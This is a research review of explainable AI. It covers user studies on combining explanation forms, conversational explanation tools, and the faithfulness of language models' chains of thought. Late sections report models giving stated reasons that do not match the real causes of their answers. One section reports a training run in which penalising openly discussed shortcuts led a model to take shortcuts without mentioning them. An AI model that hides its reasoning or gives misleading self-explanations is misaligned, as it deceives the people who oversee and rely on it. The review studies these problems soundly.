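Results also depend on whether people can check the answer. In a series of maze experiments with 731 participants, overreliance varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these conditions. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Anyone can check a maze solution by tracing the route to the exit, but a layperson assessing a loan application can't check the answer this way. She may learn that income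 counted for more than loan size without being able to tell whether the bank should lend.

The contents of an example also affect how well people can check the AI's decision. In the loan study, the similar applicants were shown with the AI's predictions for them. If the model makes a systematic error, it may be wrong about those applicants as well, and three matching predictions will make the mistake look well founded. The insulin examples reported what had proved correct, which gives the reader some evidence from outside the model. Both count as example-based explanations, but a result for one may be only weak evidence about the other.

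People's own uncertainty may also matter. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues designed two studies around it, the AI's uncertainty and whether the AI's prediction was correct. Someone who already knows the answer has little use for an explanation, while someone with no idea may accept any explanation. An average that includes both groups can hide an effect on people in between.

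Testing every form with every task, display and level of AI accuracy would take many participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) explores using a multimodal language model to simulate them. One prompt gives the model an income prediction and the two nearest neighbours from the training data, and instructs it to pretend to be a person with some technical knowledge. Such simulations could help researchers decide which comparisons to run. But the model could replace people only if it made the mistakes they make, including following wrong advice for the same reasons.

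### What people prefer and what helps them

Attributions were the most popular explanations in the card study, but they had no consistent advantage in accuracy across the experiments. In the loan study, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions, but estimated accuracy was slightly higher with counterfactuals. Choosing an explanation by clarity alone would have ruled out the form with the most promising result.

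People's sense that they understand an explanation is a poor guide to whether they do. In the obesity and reoffending experiment, participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with how well they identified the features in the explanation. Some people in the group that received no explanations still commented on "the explanation", seemingly without noticing that they had none.

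Clear explanations can cause mistakes. Another experiment compared feature importance, counterfactuals, a picture of the model's decision boundary and a description of its architecture. People found feature importance and the decision boundary picture easy to understand, but they were also especially likely to misinterpret them by drawing conclusions that the explanations didn't support. They were overconfident about those conclusions, although their confidence matched their accuracy on questions that the explanation did cover.

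Röber and colleagues note the same split in earlier research on counterfactuals. People fairly consistently say they are useful and satisfying, but objective tests of understanding give mixed results.

Preferences still give designers information that accuracy doesn't, such as whether people find an explanation so tiresome that they might stop reading it. Trapp and Sadeghi (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people about explanations for a smart home. They preferred a simple statement of the cause when time was short, and a counterfactual when they wanted to fix a problem. But these preferences can't show whether the counterfactual would have helped them fix the problem faster, which an experiment could measure by timing them.

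## Do people do better with several forms than with one?

Participants in the card study chose about three explanations for each goal, but few experiments have tested whether people do better with several forms than with one. There are good reasons to expect either result.

Each form leaves something out, and a second form can fill the gap. For example, if a counterfactual left the diabetes patient thinking that only her weight mattered, an attribution would correct that impression. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano recommend combining forms for this reason and note that few researchers have tried it with laypeople.

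But a second form also gives people more to read. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2018 experiment in which 100 people took longer and were less satisfied when explanations were long, contained many concepts or repeated features. Combined explanations are almost bound to repeat features, since blood sugar would appear in the patient's attribution, her rule and one of her counterfactuals. The number of explanations might also persuade readers, if they mistake three explanations of one model for three pieces of evidence.

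An extra explanation may make real readers' decisions worse, though it could never do so for an ideal reader, who would ignore whatever she didn't need. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) therefore separates an explanation's theoretical value from its behavioural value, which is the average change in people's accuracy when they have the explanation. A second form of explanation can add theoretical value yet have zero or negative behavioural value.

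### Four methods at once

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether an explanation combining features, examples and rules helped 32 undergraduates predict what two models would do (simulatability). The students had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

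Four of the five conditions each used a single method, either LIME, Anchors, a prototype method or a decision-boundary method. The prototype method showed the most similar stored case and the features that made it similar. The decision-boundary method changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped, in effect showing a counterfactual example and the path to it. The fifth condition, the composite, showed all four explanations together.

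Hase and Bansal used two tests. The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. In both tests, half of the model's predictions were correct, so nobody could succeed just by giving the true answer.

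The table shows the change in accuracy between the two rounds, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. Some columns split the responses by dataset, and others split the same responses by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
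| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on the income data and prototypes in the counterfactual test had results clearly above zero. People who saw the composite, which included LIME, gained almost nothing on the income data, while people who saw LIME alone gained 11 points. Overload could explain this difference, but so could chance, since the margin of error is about 14 points if the two groups are treated as independent.

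The forward test also strained participants' memory. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble retaining what they had learned. The composite group had four explanations for each of 16 examples, or 64 in all. These participants did better in the counterfactual test, where they could see the explanations. But the prototype group showed the same pattern with far less to remember, so the amount of material can't fully explain it.

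Combining methods also fails when they all miss the same thing. In one item, the model classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. The altered version called the film "teary" and replaced two other words, which turned the prediction negative. Anchors gave "bittersweet" as its only condition, so its rule didn't apply to the altered review. LIME gave tiny weights to all three replaced words. The decision-boundary method replaced two of the same words with different ones, so it was hard to tell whether its example was relevant. The prototype was a review of another film, with no important words marked. After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right, and no method improved accuracy over the first round.

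Participants nevertheless rated the composite second only to LIME, on both datasets, for how well it showed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

A combination may also add little because people use only one of the explanations, and not necessarily the better one. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) gave some participants both a rule-based explanation and a feature attribution. They consistently used the rules, both to predict the model's output and to work out how to change it. On a dataset about wine quality, people using the attribution did slightly better, but the rules were quicker to use. An experiment that records only accuracy can't show whether people used one explanation or used both without benefit.

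### Text with a heatmap

In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018), five doctors preferred heatmaps of hip fractures with a written description, giving them an average score of 8.8, compared with 4.4 for heatmaps alone. They only rated the explanations, so the scores don't show whether the combination would have improved a diagnosis.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared single and combined explanations in a study of 85 doctors and medical students. Each participant judged 80 chest X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone for 20 images, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The written explanation described what was visible, including its location and severity. With only a heatmap, participants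 had to work out for themselves what the highlighted area showed.

Accuracy averaged over all images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap. This supports the worry that a fuller chain of reasoning can make a wrong prediction more convincing. Adding the heatmap made people less likely to accept wrong advice, which suggests that more explanation does not always persuade more.

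The effect of the combination depended on whether the quality of the explanations matched the correctness of the AI's advice. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right, so an accurate description of the image could accompany a wrong diagnosis. When good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, 7.1 over text alone and 4.5 over a heatmap alone. When good explanations came with wrong advice and poor ones with right advice, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, although this result fell just short of significance.

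Combining forms therefore seems to help people use a signal that is already there, which is close to what Jin and colleagues want from verifiability. If convincing explanations accompany wrong answers, two forms can mislead people just as one can. A hospital would have to check how often this happens with its own system before expecting a benefit.

On average, the clinicians ranked text alone slightly above the combination, even though text alone left them most exposed to the AI's mistakes, so their preferences would have misled a designer. The combination took barely longer than text alone (43.1 seconds per image against 42.8), and clinicians took 36.0 seconds with no explanation.

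### Improving a model instead of judging its predictions

*EXMOS* (2024) reports a clearer gain in a different kind of task. Seventy people with healthcare experience had 15 minutes to make a diabetes model more accurate by editing its training data, for example by dropping a feature or excluding extreme values. One group saw feature importance and decision rules. Another saw information about the training data, such as its quality and how each feature was distributed. A third group saw all of this.

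In the group that saw everything, 89% improved the model, and their models were significantly more accurate than those of either other group. The paper gives 59% for the group with information about the data and 40% for the group with features and rules, but these percentages fit the group sizes only if they are swapped. People who saw everything found the task more demanding. They did no better on questions about how the system worked, and they trusted it about as much as the others.

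This is good evidence that information about the data helps people who are editing the data. It is weaker evidence about mixing forms, because one group already had features and rules together and no group had either alone. Dropouts may also have affected the result. The researchers excluded 22 of the 92 recruits because they hadn't answered every question or finished the tasks, which left 25, 27 and 18 people in the three groups. If the groups started out about equal in size, the one with the most to read lost the most people, and those who stayed may have been unusually persistent.

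### Enriched attributions

Adding to a feature attribution has so far improved laypeople's satisfaction more than their understanding. In a doctoral thesis on explanation interfaces, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) showed 80 people the SHAP values behind a car insurance price. One group saw only these values. A second also got context, such as notes on how the model worked and which personal details it ignored. A third could sort the features and see what the price would have been with a different value, such as a more expensive car. A fourth had both additions.

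| What participants saw | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions only | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| Attributions and context | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| Attributions and exploration | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Attributions, context and exploration | 15.1 | 4.8 |

Context and exploration each raised satisfaction significantly. Only context seemed to improve understanding, and that effect was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The group given both was the most satisfied but gave fewer correct answers than the group given context alone.

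The exploration condition comes closest to mixing forms, since it let people compare a feature's contribution with the effect of changing that feature. But this comparison had little chance to help, because people could answer most of the questions from the attributions alone. The questions were about whether a feature affected the price, in which direction, and whether it would affect another person's price differently. The result might have been different if people had been asked what the price would be with a cheaper car.

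In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested explanations given as text and as a chart in an app for people with chronic pain. The app asked about a recent episode of pain and recommended something to try, such as a mindfulness exercise. The chart showed which of the person's answers counted most towards the recommendation. The text gave a reason, for instance that negative emotions make pain feel worse.

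Each of the 262 participants used a version with either a chart or a text explanation, and then a version with both. About 84% of those who started with the chart preferred the combination, as did 74% of those who started with text. Some liked having an overview and the details together. Others found the combination too much at first glance or saw no point in the chart.

Szymanski and colleagues report that people found the combination more useful, but no more trustworthy, transparent, persuasive or satisfying. The gain in usefulness is hard to reconcile with their other figures. On a 100-point scale, average usefulness ratings rose by 1.6 points among people with a low need for cognition and fell by 3.9 among those with a high need. Most people in both groups still said they preferred the combination.

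Everyone saw the combination second, after some practice with the app. The text also contained medical facts that the chart lacked, and people may have wanted those facts rather than a mixture of text and graphics. The study did not measure understanding, which Szymanski and colleagues consider a limitation, partly because earlier research had found that laypeople preferred explanations they did worse with, without realizing it.

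### More examples

Extra information in the same form can also help. In Bove's other experiment, 109 people advised an imaginary designer whose loan application an AI had rejected. One group saw a single counterfactual example, such as a shorter loan that the model would have accepted. A second group saw several, and a third saw several with tools for comparing them, including a rating of how feasible each change was.

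All three groups answered the same seven questions about an example that everyone had seen. The average score was 4.2 with one counterfactual, 5.1 with several and 5.0 with several and the comparison tools. Both improvements were significant. In their written answers, people with one counterfactual were also more likely to make up reasons, such as the lack of a savings account. Seeing more examples may have reduced this guessing.

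Seeing several examples also caused a new mistake. Fifteen people thought they could combine changes from different examples. One wanted the designer to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, although these changes came from three separate counterfactuals, any one of which would have been enough. The comparison tools did not raise scores on a longer, 14-question test, but more people used feasibility to choose between the examples.

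Adding an example of a different kind was less popular in a study of case-based reasoning, a type of AI that solves new problems by looking up similar old ones. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, asked 89 people, most with a technical background, to judge explanations of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The system justified each prediction with the most similar past case, shown either alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in words, or with a counterexample, meaning the most similar case on the other side of the limit.

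Gates and colleagues expected the table, the text and the counterexample each to improve ratings over the similar case alone. The table and the text made no significant difference, and the counterexample lowered ratings. On a five-point scale, people rated the counterexample about 0.4 points below the table for helping them assess the system's decision, and about 0.3 points below it for trust. After adjustment for whether the prediction was right and how similar the past case was, the counterexample scored below all three alternatives on every measure.

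Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result here, because about half of the predictions were wrong and participants weren't told which. A second case with the opposite outcome gives people a reason to doubt the system, which is sensible when the system is this unreliable. Gates and colleagues asked participants whether the explanations were informative, convincing and trustworthy, but not whether the person was really over the limit. They also cite earlier research in which counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong. A counterexample could therefore improve decisions while making an explanation less popular, though nobody has shown that it does.

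### All at once, in sequence or on demand

If several forms overload people, it might help to show the forms one at a time rather than together. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared the two arrangements with 20 people, half of them machine learning experts. Ten people worked through three explanations in sequence, and the other ten generated and studied all three together. The explanations were a partial dependence curve, a Kernel SHAP attribution and permutation importance, which measures how much less accurate a model becomes when someone shuffles the values of one feature.

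Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.38), but they were too small to rule out a real difference. When each person in one group is compared with each person in the other, members of one group were more satisfied in about 62 of the 100 pairs, counting ties as half, a lead that chance could easily produce. In the last task, participants also compared all three explanations, which would have made the two arrangements more alike. The study doesn't test whether mixing forms helps, because all three explanations are feature-based.

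Another option is to show a short explanation first and let people open more detail. One participant in the *EXMOS* study asked for very abstract information at the start, with details for anyone interested. Szymanski and colleagues suggest something similar for people who find text and a chart together too much. This keeps the screen simple, but it relies on people to recognize when they need more. Bove excluded nine participants who answered the questions without interacting with the interface.

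In Sun's fact-checking experiment, 208 people received advice from an AI and could choose whether to open the documents it had used. Some also saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict or its uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use the explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the documents. Checking the documents may have made people less reliant on the AI, which would be a reason for designers to make them prominent. It is also possible that less reliant people were already more likely to check, in which case the people most at risk of following bad advice would be the least likely to open the documents.

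Whether people make their own decision before seeing the explanation also matters. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants predicted whether a student would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation, and then decided again. Researchers need both decisions to tell whether people changed their minds. They could also reveal several explanations one at a time and record a decision after each. They would need to vary the order of the explanations, since people may become less willing to change their answer each time they repeat it.

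### Crediting the combination

Many papers on explainable AI in healthcare never test their explanations on people. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* narrowed 13,860 search results to 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations of a working AI. Of the 274 papers on healthcare applications that reached the last round of checks, 84 had no evaluation with users and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation. Even a study with users can isolate the effect of combining two types of explanation only if some participants see each type alone.

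Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its patients should see an attribution (A) together with a counterfactual example (B). It could measure how accurately people make decisions, written acc, with each explanation and with both:

gain from adding a form = acc(A + B) − the larger of acc(A) and acc(B)

A positive result would justify showing both. It wouldn't show that the mixture was responsible, because people with A + B also have more information than people with one explanation. Bove's participants did better with several counterfactuals than with one, and no second form was involved. The clinic therefore needs two more groups, one with a second attribution (A′) and one with a second counterfactual (B′):

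gain from mixing forms = acc(A + B) − the larger of acc(A + A′) and acc(B + B′)

For the diabetes patient, attribution A might compare her with the clinic's average and A′ with a similar patient. Counterfactual B might change her weight and B′ her blood sugar. If two counterfactuals help people as much as a counterfactual and an attribution, the benefit comes from the added information rather than from combining two forms. The added explanations should take about equally long to read and, as far as possible, be equally informative. They can't match perfectly, because an attribution and a counterfactual contain different facts about the model.

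None of these experiments includes all of those groups. Hase and Bansal tested each method alone and all four together, but no group saw two explanations of the same form. Bove compared one counterfactual with several but did not add another form. Kayser and colleagues showed some images with no explanation, some with text, some with a heatmap and some with both. Reading time is unlikely to explain why people did better with both than with text alone when the AI was wrong, since the two took almost equally long. But the design can't separate the effect of the heatmap's form from the effect of the information it added.

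The clinic should also include a group that sees a meaningless added explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts using similar examples, LIME heatmaps or heatmaps that highlighted words at random. All three types of explanation improved their decisions. If even random highlights can improve decisions, a gain over no explanation is weak evidence that people learned anything from the content. As in tests of a single form, the clinic would also need to report decisions separately for right and wrong advice.

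## Can a language model combine the forms in words?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can mix several forms of explanation in one paragraph. It can put into words the attributions, examples and rules that other algorithms computed for a separate model, such as the clinic's diabetes model. It can also explain its own answer, often through a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Mistakes are easier to catch when the language model is describing computed results, because anyone can compare its words with those results.

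### Explaining another model

Suppose the diabetes patient asks why she is at high risk and whether losing weight would help. A good reply might read:

> Your score is 80, and 70 or more counts as high risk. Everyone who has high blood sugar and is overweight is high risk. Compared with the clinic's average patient, your blood sugar adds 27.5 points and your weight adds 12.5. If you weren't overweight, your score would be 50.

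A rule, an attribution and a counterfactual follow the first sentence. To produce them, a system has to work out which forms answer the question, run the methods, and turn the results into sentences, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does all three. A language model translates the user's question into a command in a small programming language. The commands include ones for attributions, counterfactuals, interactions and the typical mistakes of the model being explained. The language covers 30 of 31 questions from a list that Liao, Gruen and Miller drew up with designers.

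The translation can pick the wrong form. If the system treats "would losing weight help?" as a request for an attribution, the patient will read that her weight contributes 12.5 points. That is true, but losing the weight would lower her score by 30. On test questions about three datasets, the best translator produced exactly the right command 64% to 77% of the time. This fell to 24% to 51% when the question needed a combination of commands missing from its training data. TalkToModel allows only valid commands, so a wrong one can still run and return a clear answer to a different question. Language models have improved a lot since 2022, but a better translator can't remove the ambiguity from a vague question. TalkToModel's replies restate which cases and changes they cover, so an attentive user can notice some misreadings.

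Running the method requires choices about baselines and samples, which affect any explanation. TalkToModel computes LIME with four settings as well as Kernel SHAP, then picks the attribution whose top features change the prediction most when altered. This is sensible for a single patient, but two patients could get numbers from different methods. In the toy model, LIME gives about 53 points for high blood sugar and SHAP gives 27.5, so patients who compared their replies could draw the wrong conclusion unless the text named the method.

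For the last step, TalkToModel fills in prepared sentences, so it cannot make anything up. Newer systems let a language model write freely. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) checked this kind of text for errors in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They gave five language models the details of 400 people who had received an unfavourable decision about a loan, a promotion, remedial classes or a law school place. Each prompt included the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the texts correctly stated a feature's value, the direction of its effect and its rank in importance.

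| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Of the errors in direction, 86% presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, perhaps surprisingly. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, saying that more experience goes with stability and commitment. More women than men had that amount of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

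The language models also produced false reasons when none of the features supported the decision. For a third of the students, all three features pointed towards passing, but the cut-off was so low that a 10% predicted risk of failing was enough for remedial classes. Two of the language models presented some of these favourable features as risks, and described students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". A weak language model might similarly list the diabetes patient's exercise among the reasons for her high risk, even though it takes five points off her score.

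Software can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracts the order, direction and value of each feature from a text, and ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table. The writer then gets a list of mistakes and revises the text. He and Martens started with 100 texts, choosing the worst of four batches, and found errors in about 30. After two revisions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three still had errors. When they added a second critic to make the text flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

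This check covers only what is in the table. These texts are meant to read like stories with causes and effects, so a language model may add a reason that can't be checked against the SHAP values, such as that a long loan is risky because more can go wrong before the borrower repays it.

### Does conversation help people?

Conversation helps people find an explanation, but there is little evidence that it helps them judge a prediction. Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine learning professionals to answer ten questions about a diabetes model, five with a conversational system called TalkToModel and five with a dashboard. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 92% of those answers right. With the dashboard, they answered 75% and got 66% of those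 right. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

The questions were about what the explanations contained, so the study tested whether people could look up information in them. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. Answering these required several clicks in the right places.

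He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave 306 people the harder task of judging ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The other four could also consult the same five tools: a feature shape, a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, the path through a decision tree, and a tool for changing the application and seeing the new prediction. One of these groups used a dashboard, one used a chat with buttons, one used a similar chat that steered people towards the features they had relied on at first, and one talked freely with an assistant built on GPT-4.

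| What participants had | Final decisions that were right | Final decisions that matched the AI's advice | Switched to the AI's advice when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own decision when it was right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Steered chat | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
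| GPT-4 assistant | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

All four interfaces made people follow the AI more and made them much more likely to abandon a correct decision for a wrong one. People using the GPT-4 assistant were significantly more likely to do this than people using the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone. The GPT-4 group also spent the longest on the study, 62 minutes on average compared with 34 for the dashboard group, so haste can't explain the result.

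According to the abstract, conversation improved understanding and trust, but the results give this little support. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. The groups differed on only one trust scale, which measured how understandable and predictable the AI seemed. The dashboard and both scripted chats scored higher on it than advice alone, but did not differ significantly from each other.

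The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three on an objective measure of understanding, which compared the three features people said had influenced their decision with the SHAP ranking. Someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly, so the result on overreliance is the stronger evidence against the assistant. However, people in the chats had to open at least two explanations before moving on, so some of the extra persuasion may have come from seeing more explanations.

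In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested a newer assistant in a task where people had good reason to doubt the model. They trained a bicycle-rental model on too little data, so that it predicted, for example, higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw the same plots of how each feature contributed to the predictions. Some could ask a language model about the plots, while others had a fixed page of questions and answers.

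Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles, compared with the model's 121. The assistant made no measurable difference. People who had it answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and identified 34% of the model's weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for people who had the fixed page. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change much, but their figures are compatible with the assistant lowering the average error by about 10 bicycles or raising it by about 15. They also report that participants made only modest use of the available help.

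### Explaining its own answer

When a language model answers a question itself, the explanation can come from the same process as the answer. Suppose a doctor shows a brain scan to a language model that can read images. Its chain of thought might be:

> The rim of this mass brightens after the dye is injected, and that matters more than its small size. The mass looks like a textbook case of a high-grade tumour. Brightening of this kind usually indicates a high grade, so the tumour is probably high-grade.

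| Part of the answer | Form it resembles | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The rim brightens after the dye | A labelled region | What a heatmap would leave her to recognise |
| That matters more than its small size | Feature attribution | A comparison of two features |
| It looks like a textbook case | Typical example | A case to compare the scan with |
| Enhancement usually indicates a high grade | Decision rule | The general statement that links the region to the grade |

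The written answer therefore gives both steps that a heatmap leaves the doctor to work out. She can check the first on the scan and the second in a textbook.

These sentences have the form of an attribution, an example and a rule, but the model wrote them without the computation that normally produces each. It didn't run an algorithm to measure how much the rim mattered or search for a textbook case. The sentences may still be accurate, but their form isn't evidence of that.

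The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) classes chains of thought among the methods that make a model interpretable by design, which would be right if the answer always depended on the written steps. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and both the question and the text so far influence what comes next. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes two routes to an answer. The question can lead to the reasoning and the reasoning to the answer, or the question can lead straight to the answer without the reasoning affecting it.

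Suppose the hospital that made the scan treats mostly severe cases, and its name appears in a corner of the image. The language model might answer "high-grade" because of the name and still write the paragraph about the bright rim. It has learned from text in which people give reasons, and few doctors would give the hospital's name as a reason. It would therefore produce fluent medical reasoning whether its answer came from the rim or the name.

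*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful chain to give a correct, simplified account of what caused the answer, which doesn't have to include every calculation. The chain may contain bad reasoning if the model did reason badly. A chain that omitted the hospital's name would fail this standard because it would leave out the main cause.

### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

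Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by changing something and seeing if the answer changes. Each kind of test checks for a different way reasoning can be unfaithful.

- **Add a hint.** A researcher slips a suggested answer into the question. If the language model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning has left out a cause. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which this happened frequently.
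- **Change the reasoning.** If altering the written steps leaves the answer the same, the answer may not have depended on them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites research from 2026 in which models went on writing long after they had settled on an answer.
- **Change the stated reason.** If the text calls the bright rim decisive, a scan without one should get a different answer. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) turns this into a formal test, and suggests that developers could train models to pass it.

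*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that the influence of the written steps on the answer varies substantially from task to task, so a single faithfulness score for a language model would mean little. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, so it is more likely to be faithful for a long calculation than for a scan that the model could classify at once.

Another approach compares a language model's stated reasons with an attribution computed from its behaviour. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) did this for models that classified financial records, and found that the direction a model gave for a feature's effect sometimes contradicted the SHAP values. For Gemma 2 9B, a small model, the two agreed 50.0% of the time on average, which is chance level for two directions, and 57.2% when the researchers also asked for a rationale. The paper suggests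 that the models relied on what the feature names implied. SHAP is an imperfect standard, but its flaws seem unlikely to explain agreement this low.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. In a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), penalising shortcuts that the model discussed openly raised the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them from 11.2% to 36.4%.

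### The case for self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests become less useful as language models improve, because newer models fall for hints less often. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, much as Hase and Bansal did with students. They gave 18 language models yes/no questions, mostly drawn from tables of data, such as whether a patient has heart disease. An observer saw a model's answer and predicted its answer to a second case, which usually differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

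gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Results were similar when observers saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. By subject, the gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

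Most of this benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated language model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. So about nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have guessed. The remainder was small but appeared in all five families, which is some evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

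Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

That example also shows the best argument for explanations in words, which is that a reader can test them. The stated principle was specific enough that one further question showed it did not hold. A heatmap of the dilemma would have given the reader much less to test. The doctor with the brain scan could likewise ask what the answer would be without the bright rim, or whether the hospital's name played any part.

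If she asks about the altered scan in the same conversation, the model's answer may just follow from the reasons it has already given. It is safer to submit the altered scan as a new case and compare the answers. Repeating the check a few times also helps, since some language models give different answers to the same question. The check takes effort and a way to alter the scan, so a hospital might have to build it into the software.

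The benefit to people is much less certain, because the observers in Mayne and colleagues' tests were five other language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included a study with 28 student volunteers, and Mayne and colleagues describe the paper's findings as positive. Predicting a model's next answer is also different from knowing whether to accept its current one, as the loan study showed for conversations about another model.

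A direct test would show four groups of people the same answers from a language model. The first group would get no explanation, the second would get the model's own explanation, and the third would get another model's explanation. The fourth would get the model's own explanation and a button for rerunning the model on altered cases. The researchers would record how often each group accepted right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones. If the second and third groups did equally well, the explanations would be useful only as general arguments about the case. If the fourth group rejected more wrong answers than the second without rejecting more right ones, the benefit would come from being able to check the reasons.
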